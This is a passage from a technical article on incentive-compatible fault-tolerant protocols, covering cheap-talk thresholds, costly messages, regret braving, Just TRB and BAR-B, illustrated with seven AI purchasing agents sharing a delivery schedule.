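| k + t | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Small error | 4 |

A punishment strategy is a fallback plan. If all but k + t participants carry it out, the rest end up worse off than in the equilibrium, whatever they do. A broadcast channel prevents a sender from telling different participants different things. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted system that ties each cryptographic key to its owner. "Cryptography" here means assuming that the participants have too little computing power to solve certain mathematical problems.

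In the rows with a small error, the outcome may differ slightly from the mediator's, and a deviator may gain up to ε. The designer can make ε as small as desired, but not zero. A selfish participant deviates for any gain, so the designer has to add a reward for compliance, or a penalty for deviating, that is larger than ε.

In the first row, each selfish colluder adds three to the threshold, the same as each Byzantine participant. Knowing what the colluders want first helps in the second row, where each colluder adds two and each Byzantine participant still adds three. With cryptography alone, each colluder adds one and each Byzantine participant adds three.

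### Where the numbers come from

Participants can use secret sharing to replace a mediator. To share a secret number, its owner picks a random polynomial of degree k + t whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives each participant the polynomial's value at a different point. Any k + t of these shares reveal nothing about the secret, but k + t + 1 of them determine it. The participants calculate with the shares instead of the secret numbers, then announce their shares of the result.

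With k = 2 and t = 1 the polynomial is a cubic, and two different cubics can agree at no more than three points. If three of ten participants announce false shares, the true cubic still matches the seven honest shares. A false cubic can match at most six shares, three honest and three false, so the honest participants can identify the true one. With nine participants, both cubics could match six shares, and nobody could tell which was right. In general the true polynomial matches n − (k + t) shares and a false one at most 2(k + t), which gives the first threshold, n > 3k + 3t.

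A punishment strategy lets the group be smaller because the honest participants only need to notice that a coalition has lied, rather than correct every lie. With eight participants, they can accept a cubic only if it matches at least seven shares. A false cubic matches at most six, so they never accept one. If the Byzantine participant lies alone, seven good shares remain and the group carries on without triggering the punishment. If two or three participants lie, there may be no cubic that qualifies, in which case the rest carry out the punishment.

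This rule fails with seven participants. They would have to accept a cubic that matches six shares, and three liars can produce a false cubic that does. One honest participant would then appear to have announced the only wrong share.

Check numbers fix this at the price of a small error. In one of their proofs, Abraham and colleagues use a version in which the holder of a share a also has a number y, and another participant has b and c, chosen so that

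a + y × b = c.

A holder can get a false share accepted only by guessing b. The group can therefore discard false shares, with a small chance of missing one. Members can compare results over broadcast, which sends everyone the same message. If three of seven participants lie, four honest shares remain, just enough to determine a cubic. This is the third threshold, n > 2k + 2t. A complete protocol must also protect the earlier steps, and Abraham and colleagues use existing secure computation methods for this.

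When half the group or more may deviate, the honest participants cannot recover the result without the others' shares, and a coalition could learn it first and then stop sending messages. The cryptographic protocols limit this advantage by ensuring that if one participant knows the answer with probability p, the others know it with probability at least p − ε, where ε is small. A smaller ε can make these protocols run longer.

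### Why smaller groups fail

Abraham and colleagues also proved that the first four thresholds cannot be lowered in general. If n is 3k + 3t or less, cheap talk without a punishment strategy cannot solve some problems that a mediator can, and no single protocol works for all utilities. At 2k + 3t or less, known utilities and a punishment strategy are not enough, even if a small error is allowed. At 2k + 2t or less, adding broadcast does not help. At k + 3t or less, cryptography is not enough without a public-key infrastructure.

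Several of these proofs use a game in which some players gain if Byzantine agreement fails. In one proof, with k = 2 and t = 1, the game has seven players in groups A, B and C of three, two and two, and a coin toss gives each group a starting bit, 0 or 1. Each player declares itself good or bad, and good players also choose a bit. The outcome is sound if at least four good players choose the same bit and, when those players all started with the same bit, they choose that one. Good players who chose this bit then get 1 and everyone else gets 0. If the outcome is not sound, good players get 0 and bad players get 16.

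With a mediator, each player reports a bit, receives the majority bit and chooses it, so everyone gets a payoff of 1. Three deviators cannot stop the other four from agreeing, and they get 0 if they declare themselves bad. A cheap-talk protocol that worked as well would have to get seven players to agree when any one of the three groups might be lying.

No protocol can guarantee agreement among three groups if any one of them may lie. In a thought experiment, two copies of each group form a ring, with A, B and C starting with bit 0, followed by A, B and C starting with bit 1. All six follow the protocol and exchange messages with their neighbours. Any two neighbours receive the same messages as they would in a real run in which the third group lies by imitating the other four members of the ring. They must therefore agree, and if they started with the same bit, they must settle on it. So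 the C that started with 0 settles on 0, like its neighbour B, and the A that started with 1 settles on 1, like its neighbour B. But this C and this A are also neighbours, so they must agree, which is a contradiction.

At least one of the real groups can therefore make agreement fail, and Abraham and colleagues show that it can do so with a probability of at least one in six. Its members declare themselves bad and get an average payoff of at least 16/6, or about 2.7, compared with 1 for following the protocol. Because they gain more by deviating, the cheap-talk protocol is not robust.

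Another proof shows why the second row of the table has no fixed limit on running time. Three players hold parts of a secret. Each gets 1 if all three learn the secret, 2 if it learns the secret while another player does not, and −3 if it gets the secret wrong. If the talk always ended by a known round, one player would still lack the secret before the last round that matters. Another player could send that player misleading messages in that round and still learn the secret from the messages it received, with no time left for the others to punish it. A working protocol therefore needs a random length, so that nobody knows which round is last. An earlier three-player protocol by the economist Ben-Porath always finished within a fixed number of rounds, so it could not work in general.

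### What seven agents would have to buy

The designer of the delivery schedule expects at most two firms to collude and at most one agent to be Byzantine. The first condition requires more than 3k + 3t agents, which is nine here, so seven are too few. Adding three participants would meet the condition, but only if they add no colluders or Byzantine agents.

The group is one participant short of meeting the second condition, since 2k + 3t is exactly 7. With an eighth participant, the group could threaten to close the bay for a week if the agents detect a coalition, with the five participants outside it refusing to sign any booking. The designer would have to know the firms' utilities to be sure that this hurts the colluders. A firm that gets 0.5 a week from the schedule and spends 1 on checks would gain from the closure.

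The threat must also be believable, because it will not deter colluders who expect the others to back down. Closing the bay also hurts the honest firms, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that punishers may end up much worse off. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that groups without Byzantine participants can avoid empty threats if n is greater than 3k. Seven agents could tolerate a colluding pair without any punishment strategy.

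Seven agents are enough for the third condition, since 2k + 2t is 6. The designer has to provide broadcast, for instance through a notice board that shows every agent the same messages, and accept a small error. The board's operator would have less power than a mediator because it would not see the agents' private messages. The fourth condition also holds, since k + 3t is 5, and it requires cryptography instead of broadcast. The fifth needs only four agents, but it requires trusted keys. If the warehouse operator already issues one key to each firm, this may be the easiest requirement to meet.

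The designer could instead try to reduce k or t. Seven agents satisfy the first condition whenever k + t is at most 2, so preventing either the collusion or the Byzantine fault would be enough. Geffner and Tennenholtz discourage collusion by adding actions to the game. Suppose a pirate can also betray. If exactly two pirates don't cooperate, one defecting and the other betraying, the betrayer kills the defector and takes all 300 coins. A plan to defect together now fails because each partner would do better by betraying the other.

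They prove that a designer can protect any Nash equilibrium in this way against coalitions of any size. The guarantee, called a semi-strong equilibrium, is weaker than resilience because a coalition may still have a profitable joint plan, but at least one member will want to break it. In the warehouse, the new action could be a report that earns the reporter a reward and its partner a fine. That might break up a coalition between two rival firms. It would have little effect on two agents with the same owner, who has no reason to let one report the other. A Byzantine agent may also ignore the reward.

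### The price of late messages

These thresholds can fall below the 3t + 1 of Castro and Liskov because they assume a synchronous network, which the Internet is not. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, studied networks in which every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time:

| n must be greater than | What the participants need | Guarantee | Smallest group for k = 2, t = 1 |
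|---|---|---|---|
| 4k + 4t | Nothing further | Exact | 13 |
| 3k + 4t | A punishment strategy, known utilities and "wills" | Exact | 11 |
| 3k + 3t | Nothing further | Small error | 10 |
| 2k + 3t | A stronger punishment strategy, known utilities and "wills" | Small error | 8 |

Seven agents meet none of these conditions. Without punishment, an exact guarantee needs three more participants in an asynchronous network than in a synchronous one, because the group cannot wait for silent agents. Thirteen agents must be able to finish with messages from only ten, three of whom may deviate. Geffner and Halpern (2021) proved in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that the condition n > 4k + 4t cannot be relaxed in general for an exact guarantee.

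A will is an instruction that an agent leaves in case the talk never ends. If some agents stall, the wills of the others carry out the punishment. In the warehouse, each agent could leave an order with the operator to keep the bay closed. Some games have a fixed default move for players who never decide. In those games, punishment helps only if the default move is itself a punishment. The stronger punishment strategy in the last row must work against 2k + 2t participants. With eight agents and k + t = 3, two agents would have to be able to punish the other six.

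A badly chosen punishment can tempt a coalition to stall. Abraham and colleagues describe a game in which the mediator tosses a coin to decide whether everyone gets 1 or 2, an average of 1.5. The punishment gives everyone 1.1, which deters players who don't know the result. But the mediator also sends each player a scrambled hint about the coin, and certain pairs can combine their hints to work out the result. If it is 1, they prefer the punishment, so they stop sending messages. Abraham and colleagues solve this by changing the mediator's strategy so that players learn essentially nothing except which action to take.

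The designer must also assume that the deviators control the timing of messages. Even if message contents are hidden from the network, the deviators can signal to it by how many empty messages they send to themselves. Abraham and colleagues conclude that if a strategy is (k,t)-robust with k at least 1, each honest or selfish participant's expected payoff must be the same however the network orders and delays messages. Giving each slot to whichever request arrives first is common, but that rule cannot be robust if the firms care who gets Tuesday at nine, because their payoffs then depend on the network.

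### Particular problems can need fewer participants

The impossibility results show that below each threshold there is some game in which cheap talk cannot replace the mediator. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern stress that cheap talk may still succeed in other games. *Fault tolerance in large games* identifies two classes of games that resist Byzantine faults, coalitions and asynchronous play to some extent without any special protocol. In λ-continuous games, no single player's action changes another's payoff by much. In anonymous games, payoffs depend on how many players choose each action, not on which players choose it.

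The delivery schedule may also be easier than the worst case. Suppose the colluding pair wants good slots but gains nothing from sending two trucks to the bay at once. Then only the Byzantine agent would sign two bookings for the same slot, and the rule of five signatures prevents double bookings even with two Byzantine agents. Seven agents with k = 2 and t = 1 therefore keep this safety property without broadcast or a punishment strategy, even if messages arrive late. The pair may still skip checks or delay rivals' bookings, so the designer needs separate incentives to discourage that.

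However, adding participants does not help if the problem has no robust solution even with a mediator. In Halpern's bargaining example, a mediator can ask everyone to stay at the table but cannot stop anyone from leaving. If one agent leaves, those who remain get nothing, regardless of how many agents there are.

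## When selfish participants will pay the cost of taking part

The thresholds for replacing a mediator apply to participants who care only about the outcome and exchange messages for free. But the owner of a purchasing agent pays for every message the agent reads or writes. Wong, Clement and colleagues (2011), in *Regret Freedom Isn't Free*, proved that if messages cost anything, no (k,t)-robust equilibrium exists in which participants communicate and benefit from doing so. They then asked how selfish participants would have to expect Byzantine participants to behave for the messages to be worth their cost.

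### Why costly messages rule out robustness

In a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, a participant never regrets following the protocol, even after learning who the Byzantine participants were and what they did. Wong, Levy and colleagues show how demanding this is with a car insurance example in *Regret-freedom isn't free*, the longer technical report behind the paper. An owner regrets buying insurance if nobody steals the car, and regrets not buying it if somebody does. The owner might also meet a millionaire who gives $1,000,000 to people without insurance. No decision is best in every case, but people still have good reasons to buy insurance.

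The theorem is about communication games, where sending a message costs the sender something and brings it no immediate benefit, and receiving one also has a cost. The participants benefit from a service that can work despite up to t Byzantine participants, but at least two of them must communicate to provide it. Wong and colleagues also assume that a participant cannot prove on its own that it sent a message. The delivery schedule fits this description if the agents write to one another directly.

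Suppose that a protocol for such a game is (k,t)-robust and that its participants do communicate. This leads to a contradiction:

1. Somebody must send the first message. Call the sender A and the recipient B, and let p be the probability, greater than zero, that A sends it.
2. B may be Byzantine and may have crashed before the start, in which case it never sends anything to anyone.
3. Suppose A follows the protocol except that it sends nothing to B. Nobody else can notice, because B passes nothing on and A could not have proved that it sent the message. The service works exactly as before.
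4. A has saved p times the cost of a message. It does better by deviating, so the protocol is not robust.

The proof needs only one possible crash and no coalition, but it relies on A being unable to prove that it wrote to B. If the warehouse operator carried all the messages and kept a log, the protocol could reward A for writing to a crashed agent, and step 3 would fail. Wong and colleagues exclude trusted monitors because they are often impractical.

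The theorem does not imply that selfish agents will stay silent. A had to decide whether to message B before it could know about the crash, so the message was a waste only in hindsight.

### Knowing who is Byzantine, or what they will do

Knowing which participant is Byzantine hardly helps if the others don't know what it will do. Suppose all the purchasing agents know that agent 7 is Byzantine. It may have crashed, in which case any agent that wrote to it would regret the wasted message, so a regret-free protocol cannot tell anyone to write to it. But agent 7 might instead give up a valuable slot to any agent that writes to it, and then the others would regret not writing. Wong and colleagues show that if a Byzantine participant can respond in ways that change another's payoff by more than the cost of one message, no equilibrium is regret-free, even one without communication.

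Now suppose the agents know how Byzantine agents behave, but not which agents are Byzantine. If Byzantine agents crash at the start, the original proof applies unchanged. The technical report also covers Byzantine agents that follow the protocol until a known time, say noon, and then ignore what the others do. The first agent to write after noon might be writing to a Byzantine agent, and would regret it if so, so nobody writes after noon. The last message before noon then gets no response, so its sender would do better not to send it. The same reasoning rules out the message before that, and so on back to the first.

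### Acting on expectations

Wong and colleagues therefore propose a weaker standard, which they call regret braving. A selfish participant follows the protocol if doing so is its best response to how it expects the Byzantine participants to act. It may regret its choice if they act differently than it expected.

In the worst-case version, a participant judges a strategy by the lowest payoff it could bring when up to t participants are Byzantine, whoever they are and whatever they do. A protocol is a k-resilient t-maximin equilibrium if no coalition of up to k participants can change its strategy to raise one member's worst-case payoff without lowering another's. The designers of the BAR-B backup service assumed that selfish participants think this way.

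*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) describes employees who choose between two servers. The old server is worth 1 to each user. The new one is worth 2 to each user, or nothing if it has too many users. Suppose its limit is three users, and one employee is Byzantine and might connect just to overload it. In the worst-case equilibrium, two selfish employees use the new server and the rest use the old one, because a third would risk getting nothing. If the Byzantine employee doesn't connect, the new server has a free place, and those on the old server regret not taking it.

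This game has no (k,t)-robust equilibrium, but Reynouard and colleagues prove that every finite game has at least one worst-case equilibrium if participants may choose their actions at random. Their definition allows for honest participants and considers only agents that deviate alone. The theorem does not guarantee that following the designer's protocol is one of these equilibria.

In the Bayesian version, each selfish participant assigns probabilities to who is Byzantine and what they will do, then compares average payoffs instead of worst cases. Given these beliefs, a protocol is a k-resilient Bayes equilibrium if no coalition of up to k participants can raise one member's average payoff without lowering another's.

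### A quorum game with seven agents

To show that such equilibria exist when messages are costly, Wong and colleagues analyse a quorum game that repeats forever. In each round, every participant chooses which of the others, if any, to message. Each message costs c to send and c to receive. A participant gets a benefit b in any round when at least q others message it. A payoff in the next round is worth d times the same payoff now, where the discount factor d is close to 1 for a patient participant. Wong and colleagues assume that b is more than 2nc.

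With seven agents, one of them possibly Byzantine, q is n − t − 1 = 5, so an agent gets its benefit even if the Byzantine one stays silent. The protocol tells each agent to write to another as long as the two have always written to each other. If more than one agent has ever failed to write to it, it stops writing to everyone. Following the protocol is a worst-case equilibrium if

b/c ≥ max( (1 + d²)(n − 1)/d², (t + k)/(1 − d) + 1 ).

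The expression with d² comes from the punishment for skipping a message. An agent that follows the protocol sends and receives at most six messages a round, so it gets at least b − 12c. Suppose A skips a message to B. In the worst case, the Byzantine agent skips B too. B has now missed two messages, so it stops writing to everyone in the next round. If the Byzantine agent also goes silent then, all the others miss two messages, and from the third round on nobody writes to anyone. A gets its benefit for only two rounds, at most b − 6c in each. Skipping the message does not pay if

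(b − 12c)/(1 − d) ≥ (1 + d)(b − 6c),

which simplifies to b/c ≥ 6(1 + d²)/d². The punishment only begins two rounds after the skipped message, so it has little effect on an impatient agent.

The other expression comes from collusion. An agent usually receives six messages and needs only five, so two colluders can agree not to send each other messages and save the cost. If the Byzantine agent also skips one of them in the same round, that colluder receives only four messages and gets no benefit. Wong and colleagues calculate that this colluder loses b once, but saves at most (t + k + 1)c in that round and (t + k)c in every later round. A patient colluder cares more about these later savings, so the benefit must be larger to deter it.

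| d | Punishment expression | Collusion expression, k = 1 | Collusion expression, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 15.4 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 13.4 | 21 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 12.1 | 201 | 301 |

For k = 1, the formula gives 30 at d = 0.5 and 21 at d = 0.9. But an agent without a partner cannot make such an agreement, and the technical report proves that the punishment expression alone is enough for lone agents. That expression equals 13.4 at d = 0.9, which is less than the 14 already assumed in the game. For a pair, the required benefit is 30 message costs at d = 0.5, falls to 16 at d = 0.8, then rises to 301 at d = 0.99.

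These conditions are sufficient but may be stricter than necessary, because they are based on the most that colluders could save. The technical report counts the savings between partners only once, which lowers the collusion expression for a pair at d = 0.9 from 31 to 13.

The delivery schedule allows for two Byzantine agents, which reduces q to four. Adding the agent's own signature gives the rule of five. The punishment expression does not depend on t, so for lone firms with d = 0.9 the benefit must still exceed 14 message costs. If the schedule is worth 10 per round, a message can cost up to about 0.7.

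Silence is an equilibrium of the quorum game, as universal shirking is in the delivery schedule, because an agent that writes when nobody else does uses resources on its messages and gains nothing. Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2019), in *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains*, found the same problem in committees that vote on blocks of transactions. If accepting an invalid block harms its members enough, a committee has an equilibrium in which it accepts exactly the valid blocks, but there is also an equilibrium in which it never accepts any block.

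### What happens when agents expect few faults

One objection to the worst-case version is that it is too pessimistic. Wong and colleagues accept that it will often be more reasonable to expect fewer faults, and that an agent willing to take a risk may do better on average. They point out that fault-tolerant designs often plan for the worst. Some broadcast protocols, for example, run t + 1 rounds even when nothing fails. But designers set t high to be safe, and a selfish agent has no reason to use the same number as its own forecast.

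As in the protocol of Aiyer and colleagues, an agent that expects no faults can gain by skipping a message. If A skips a message to B, B stops writing to A but keeps writing to everyone else. A still receives five messages and saves 2c in every later round, so it gains however large b is.

The Bayesian example of Wong and colleagues shows the same effect. Each agent believes that exactly t others are Byzantine and that each of these crashes with probability r in any round. Following the protocol is then an equilibrium if

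b/c ≥ (n + t − 1)/(rᵗd²(1 − d)) × (n − k)/(n − k − t) + n − t − 1.

With n = 7, t = 1, k = 1 and d = 0.9, the sufficient benefit is about 212 for r = 0.5 and 1,042 for r = 0.1. Wong and colleagues did not look for the lowest sufficient benefit, so these figures are much too high to use as design targets. But it makes sense that the benefit rises as r falls, because an agent that expects few crashes sees little danger in skipping a message.

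Another objection is that Byzantine participants need not behave as anyone expects. Wong and colleagues reply that fault tolerance does not depend on these expectations, which only explain why selfish participants follow the protocol. The protocol must work no matter what the Byzantine participants do, as long as there are at most t of them. If the expectations are wrong, a selfish participant may regret having followed the protocol, but the service still works.

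This answers the objection when selfish participants misjudge the Byzantine ones, but not when the designer misjudges the selfish participants. If the designer assumes that the firms fear the worst, but the firms actually expect no faults, several agents may skip messages at once. The number of deviating agents can then exceed t, in which case the proof of fault tolerance no longer applies.

### Checks that make no difference

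Checking a booking takes work, which creates a similar difficulty. Reynouard and colleagues study a protocol with the same check-and-sign rule as the delivery schedule. Nobody in their protocol can see who has checked a block. Those who sign an accepted block earn a reward, but everybody suffers a large loss if the group accepts an invalid one.

When a booking needs signatures from five of seven agents, one agent's check matters only if exactly four others would sign a bad booking. If all the selfish and honest agents check, those four would have to be Byzantine. But four Byzantine agents could also block every valid booking, so checking would earn no rewards. Under this rule, universal checking is therefore never an equilibrium without further incentives.

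Reynouard and colleagues see a conflict between the two fields. A selfish participant spends resources on a check only if its own check can affect the result, but in distributed computing, systems are designed so that no single participant can cause a failure.

One way around this is to design the protocol so that each check matters. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which selfish members check because the group might otherwise accept an invalid block. Reynouard and colleagues criticise a related scheme in which some selfish participants are told to sign without checking. If there are seven agents, one of them Byzantine, and a booking needs five signatures, three selfish agents would sign without checking. A bad booking would then have four signatures, including the Byzantine agent's, and the other three agents would check because a careless signature from any of them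 would be the fifth.

This works only if exactly one agent is Byzantine. If none are, three agents sign a bad booking without checking it, and a single checker can skip its check without harm. If one of the checkers also turns Byzantine, the bad booking gets its fifth signature.

Reynouard and colleagues therefore look for what they call global stability, meaning that following the protocol is a worst-case equilibrium for every number of Byzantine participants from zero up to a limit. They achieve it by adding fines and occasional deliberately invalid blocks.

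### When one favourable scenario is enough

Selfish participants may also deviate from a protocol for a small chance of gain. *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* (Bei, Chen and Zhang, 2012) assumes that a failure to agree would be a disaster for everyone. Its selfish agents therefore deviate only if the group would still be certain to agree, whatever crashes occur, but then they do so even if they would gain in only one crash scenario.

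Suppose three agents propose bookings 1, 2 and 3 for the same slot, and each prefers its own. For two rounds they exchange everything they have heard, and then they choose the booking with the lowest number. Agent 2 can cheat by leaving booking 1 out of its second message to agent 3. Usually this changes nothing, because agent 3 has already heard about booking 1 from agent 1. But if agent 1 crashed after writing to agent 2 and before writing to agent 3, both survivors choose booking 2. If agents 2 and 3 both cheat this way, they can end up with different bookings.

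A cautious agent of this kind has more opportunities to cheat when fewer crashes are possible, because cheating has to be safe in fewer scenarios. A protocol that resists manipulation when up to three agents may crash can therefore fail when at most one may. Bei and colleagues found a protocol that resists two colluders and a randomized one that resists up to n − 1. But if colluders can exchange an extra message after each round, no protocol resists even two colluders and a single crash.

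In *Rational Consensus*, Halpern and Vilaça (2020) consider it unreasonable to require that agreement survive every deviation, since a selfish agent might accept a small risk of disagreement for a large enough gain. They study fair agreement, in which each working agent's preference has at least a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of agents. Agents in their model lose nothing by sending messages, but the possibility of even one crash rules out a regret-free equilibrium.

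To see why, suppose agent A wants outcome 1 and all the others want 0. If nobody crashes, fairness requires that 1 have some chance of being chosen. If A crashes before sending anything, the others cannot know that anyone wanted 1, so they choose 0. Now suppose A crashes slightly later each time, so that one more of its messages gets through. At some point, a single message to some agent B changes the outcome from certainly 0 to possibly 1. B wants 0, so in that scenario it gains by pretending the message never arrived.

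As with costly messages, probabilities make an equilibrium possible. Halpern and Vilaça construct one for up to f crashes, provided f + 1 is less than n and the agents have suitable beliefs about failures. The protocol picks one agent at random and adopts its preference. Any agent that detects a lie refuses to agree to anything.

The paper first shows how a simpler version of the protocol fails. Suppose one of seven agents crashes after telling only A its preference. If A then pretends to crash too, the others never learn that preference, and the chance that A's own preference wins rises from 1/7 to 1/6. But if f other agents really do crash, the group counts f + 1 crashes, which is over the limit, and gives up. Suppose A values its own preference at 1 more than another agent's and 10 more than no agreement. A then gains by pretending if the first scenario is more than 420 times as likely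 as f real crashes, which is plausible if crashes are rare and the designer has chosen a large f to be safe. The final protocol removes this incentive by ignoring the preferences of agents that seem to have crashed early and by keeping the random choice secret until the last round.

This equilibrium depends on beliefs that may not hold for AI agents. One is that no agent is more likely to fail than another, which Halpern and Vilaça consider reasonable for identical computers. Purchasing agents that share a model break this assumption, because they are more likely to fail together than unrelated agents. Another is that news of a crash is very likely to reach a working agent outside any coalition, which becomes doubtful when colluders and crashed agents make up a large part of the group.

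### What AI agents believe about one another

A designer could try to set these beliefs through the agents' instructions. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number that one of them had initially proposed. They told some groups that Byzantine agents might be present and others that everyone was honest. None of these groups contained Byzantine agents. With the warning, groups running on the model Qwen3-14B reached a valid agreement in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long.

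The agents in this experiment had no stake in which number won, so the warning could not deter any selfish behaviour. In a protocol like the quorum game, the same pessimism might keep selfish agents honest, and the designer would have to weigh that against slower and less frequent agreement. The designer also doesn't write the instructions for other firms' agents. An owner could tell its agent that faults are rare without the other owners knowing.

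Agents can also form wrong beliefs from experience. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) estimated what a model believed about its opponent in repeated games. One opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move, so the model's best response was to cooperate. The model was wrong about this opponent in almost half of the rounds. It learned to cooperate when it identified the opponent correctly, but tended to defect when it was unsure. Defecting when unsure did less harm against opponents where defection was the best response.

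This does not establish that accurate beliefs caused the better play. Cooperation may instead have produced the accurate beliefs, because a model that happens to cooperate can see a tit-for-tat opponent reciprocate. Still, the preference for defection under uncertainty suggests that agents who know little about one another may not trust a protocol by default.

Even if a designer knows what an agent believes, the agent may not act on that belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the internal activity of three models for signs of what they had inferred about their opponents, and its subtitle reports "broken links" between observations, beliefs and actions. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) describes a test that needs no access to a model's internals. The test uses a trust game, in which one player decides how much to entrust to another. Agents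 forecast their own actions, and the researchers compare these forecasts with what the agents do against partners of fixed types. The researchers also give agents beliefs that differ from their original ones to see whether their actions change.

The designer of the delivery schedule could run the same test on the purchasing agents by telling them to expect no Byzantine agents, then one, then two, and counting how many messages and checks they skip each time. If they comply only when they expect two, the designer should change the incentives so that complying is also in their interest when they expect none.

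## Building incentives into a fault-tolerant protocol

Protocols that tolerate Byzantine participants rely on redundancy. Participants send the same message to more recipients than they would need to if everyone were reliable, so a few silent or lying members do no harm. But a selfish participant has more reason to skip these redundant messages than any others. *BAR Primer* (Clement, Li and colleagues, 2008) showed how skipping them can break a protocol that works well against Byzantine participants alone.

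### Seven agents that each forward a little less

In 1983, Dolev and Strong published an algorithm for terminating reliable broadcast, in which one participant proposes a value and all non-Byzantine participants must reach the same result, either that value or "sender faulty". The algorithm uses signed messages and takes t + 1 rounds, where t is the maximum number of Byzantine participants. In the first round, the proposer sends its signed value to everyone. A participant that receives a new value adds its own signature and, in the next round, forwards the value to everyone who has not yet signed it. It forwards at most two values, because two are enough to show that the proposer contradicted itself. At the end, a participant that has seen exactly one value accepts it. If it has seen none or two, it concludes "sender faulty".

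If the seven purchasing agents broadcast their bookings this way and up to two of them are Byzantine, the protocol takes three rounds. When the proposer is not Byzantine, the protocol requires six messages from it and five from each of the other agents. A selfish proposer can send the booking to only three agents, because at least one of them is not Byzantine and will forward it to everybody. An agent that forwards in the second round can likewise write to two agents instead of five. At least one of those two or the proposer is not Byzantine, and that agent will pass the booking on or has already done so. Clement and colleagues call this the lazy strategy and prove that one lazy participant does not endanger the broadcast, so it saves messages and loses nothing. Following the Dolev-Strong algorithm is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

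Now suppose all five non-Byzantine agents are lazy. Agent A sends a proposed booking for Tuesday at nine only to agent B and the two Byzantine agents, who stay silent. B forwards it only to those two Byzantine agents. A and B enter the booking in their schedules. The other three lazy agents never receive it, so they record "sender faulty" and their schedules show the slot as free.

This failure requires at least two Byzantine agents. With only one, the second round is also the last, and in the last round even a lazy agent forwards to everyone who has not signed.

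### Making silence visible

Clement and colleagues trace the problem to three weaknesses. Nobody can tell whether a silent participant is shirking or has nothing to forward, forwarding takes resources, and shirking has no consequences. Their repaired protocol, Just TRB, requires every participant to send exactly two messages to each of the others in every broadcast. A participant with fewer than two values to forward sends dummy messages that take the same resources to send. If a participant sends too few messages, the recipient permanently stops sending it anything.

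An agent could exploit this punishment by deliberately provoking others into cutting off contact, so that it has fewer messages to send. Just TRB therefore adds a "penance". Whenever the proposer has stopped sending messages to an agent, that agent must send an extra message to each agent it still communicates with.

These extra messages are sized to cancel the saving exactly. Over seven broadcasts, an agent on good terms with all six colleagues sends 2 × 7 × 6 = 84 ordinary messages. If it falls out with one, it sends 70 ordinary messages and five penance messages, each 2.8 times the size of an ordinary one, which is equivalent to 84 ordinary messages. If it falls out with two, it sends 56 ordinary messages and eight penance messages, each 3.5 times the ordinary size, and the total is the same.

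An agent can save only by dealing with nobody, and then it benefits at most from its own turn. Clement and colleagues prove that following Just TRB is an equilibrium for participants who judge by the worst case, provided that taking part is worth its cost. For seven agents, two of them possibly Byzantine, the condition is

p + 6b ≥ 84c

where c is the cost of an ordinary message, b is what each agent gains from a successful broadcast, and p is its extra gain when the group accepts its own proposal. Even if p is zero, a broadcast worth 14 messages is enough.

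### A backup service in three layers

Just TRB assumes that messages arrive in fixed rounds. BAR-B, the backup service of Aiyer and colleagues, uses similar ideas on a network where messages may be late. Its members store pieces of one another's files, and each may use as much space on other machines as it contributes. The design has three layers:

- The bottom layer keeps a shared log. Members agree on a sequence of commands and each carries them out on its own copy, so that together they act like one reliable machine.
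- The middle layer assigns tasks to individual members and records whether they responded.
- The top layer is the backup application, which defines the valid answers to each request and the penalty for any other answer.

The middle layer saves space and bandwidth. If a hundred members all stored everything in the log, 100 MB of data would take up 10 GB. The layers also keep the hardest incentive problems in one place. The lower two guarantee that every request ends in an answer or proof that none came, so the application designer does not have to give anyone a reason to reply.

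### Who may propose, and why this takes 3t + 2 members

The shared log is based on Castro and Liskov's protocol, in which one leader proposes all commands until the others suspect it of being faulty. A selfish leader has no reason to propose other members' commands. A Byzantine leader can also work only just fast enough to avoid suspicion. *Byzantine Replication Under Attack* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2008) points out that faulty members can make some protocols extremely slow without violating safety or liveness.

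In BAR-B, the role of proposer passes to the next member after every command. A slow member delays the group only on its own turns, and every member has a reason to keep participating because it can expect a regular turn.

Aiyer and colleagues first tried to build the log on consensus, where a replacement for a late proposer may put forward its own value. This gave the replacement a selfish reason to discard the original proposal. They switched to terminating reliable broadcast, which allows only the proposer's command or an empty result. A replacement leader asks the others whether they saw the command. It completes the broadcast if any did and otherwise records the empty result, and it gains nothing from either outcome.

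The original proposer does care about the outcome. Suppose a replacement leader has found no trace of the command and is about to record the empty result. The proposer could call early for another leader, hoping the new one will find a copy. It could also pretend to the next leader that it never heard about the empty result. Aiyer and colleagues describe both tricks in their extended report and prevent them by excluding the proposer from every step after its own attempt.

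The other n − 1 members must then be able to finish without it, even if t of them are Byzantine. This requires n − 1 ≥ 3t + 1, or n ≥ 3t + 2. Five members can tolerate one Byzantine member and eight can tolerate two. The seven purchasing agents can tolerate only one, but could tolerate two under Castro and Liskov's protocol.

### Reasons to send every message on time

Each BAR-B member keeps a queue for every other member. The queue contains the messages the member will send, with gaps between them for messages it expects to receive. The member sends nothing beyond a gap until a suitable message has filled it. A member that withholds an expected message therefore stops receiving messages from the member waiting for it, and no third party has to judge who was at fault.

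This threat deters a proposer only if the proposer needs answers from nearly everyone. With seven agents and t = 1, it needs five out of six, which leaves little room for delays. Each proposer therefore also publishes a list of members that have been silent for too long. Once a member appears on the lists of t + 1 proposers, everyone ignores it. At least one of those proposers is not Byzantine, so false accusations alone cannot exclude anyone. Skipping even one agent now risks exclusion by the whole group, because the Byzantine members may add their accusations to that agent's. The threat no longer depends on large quorums, so the required number of answers can fall to (n + t)/2, rounded up, which is four for the seven agents. Any two groups of four among the six agents other than the proposer share at least two members, at least one of whom is not Byzantine.

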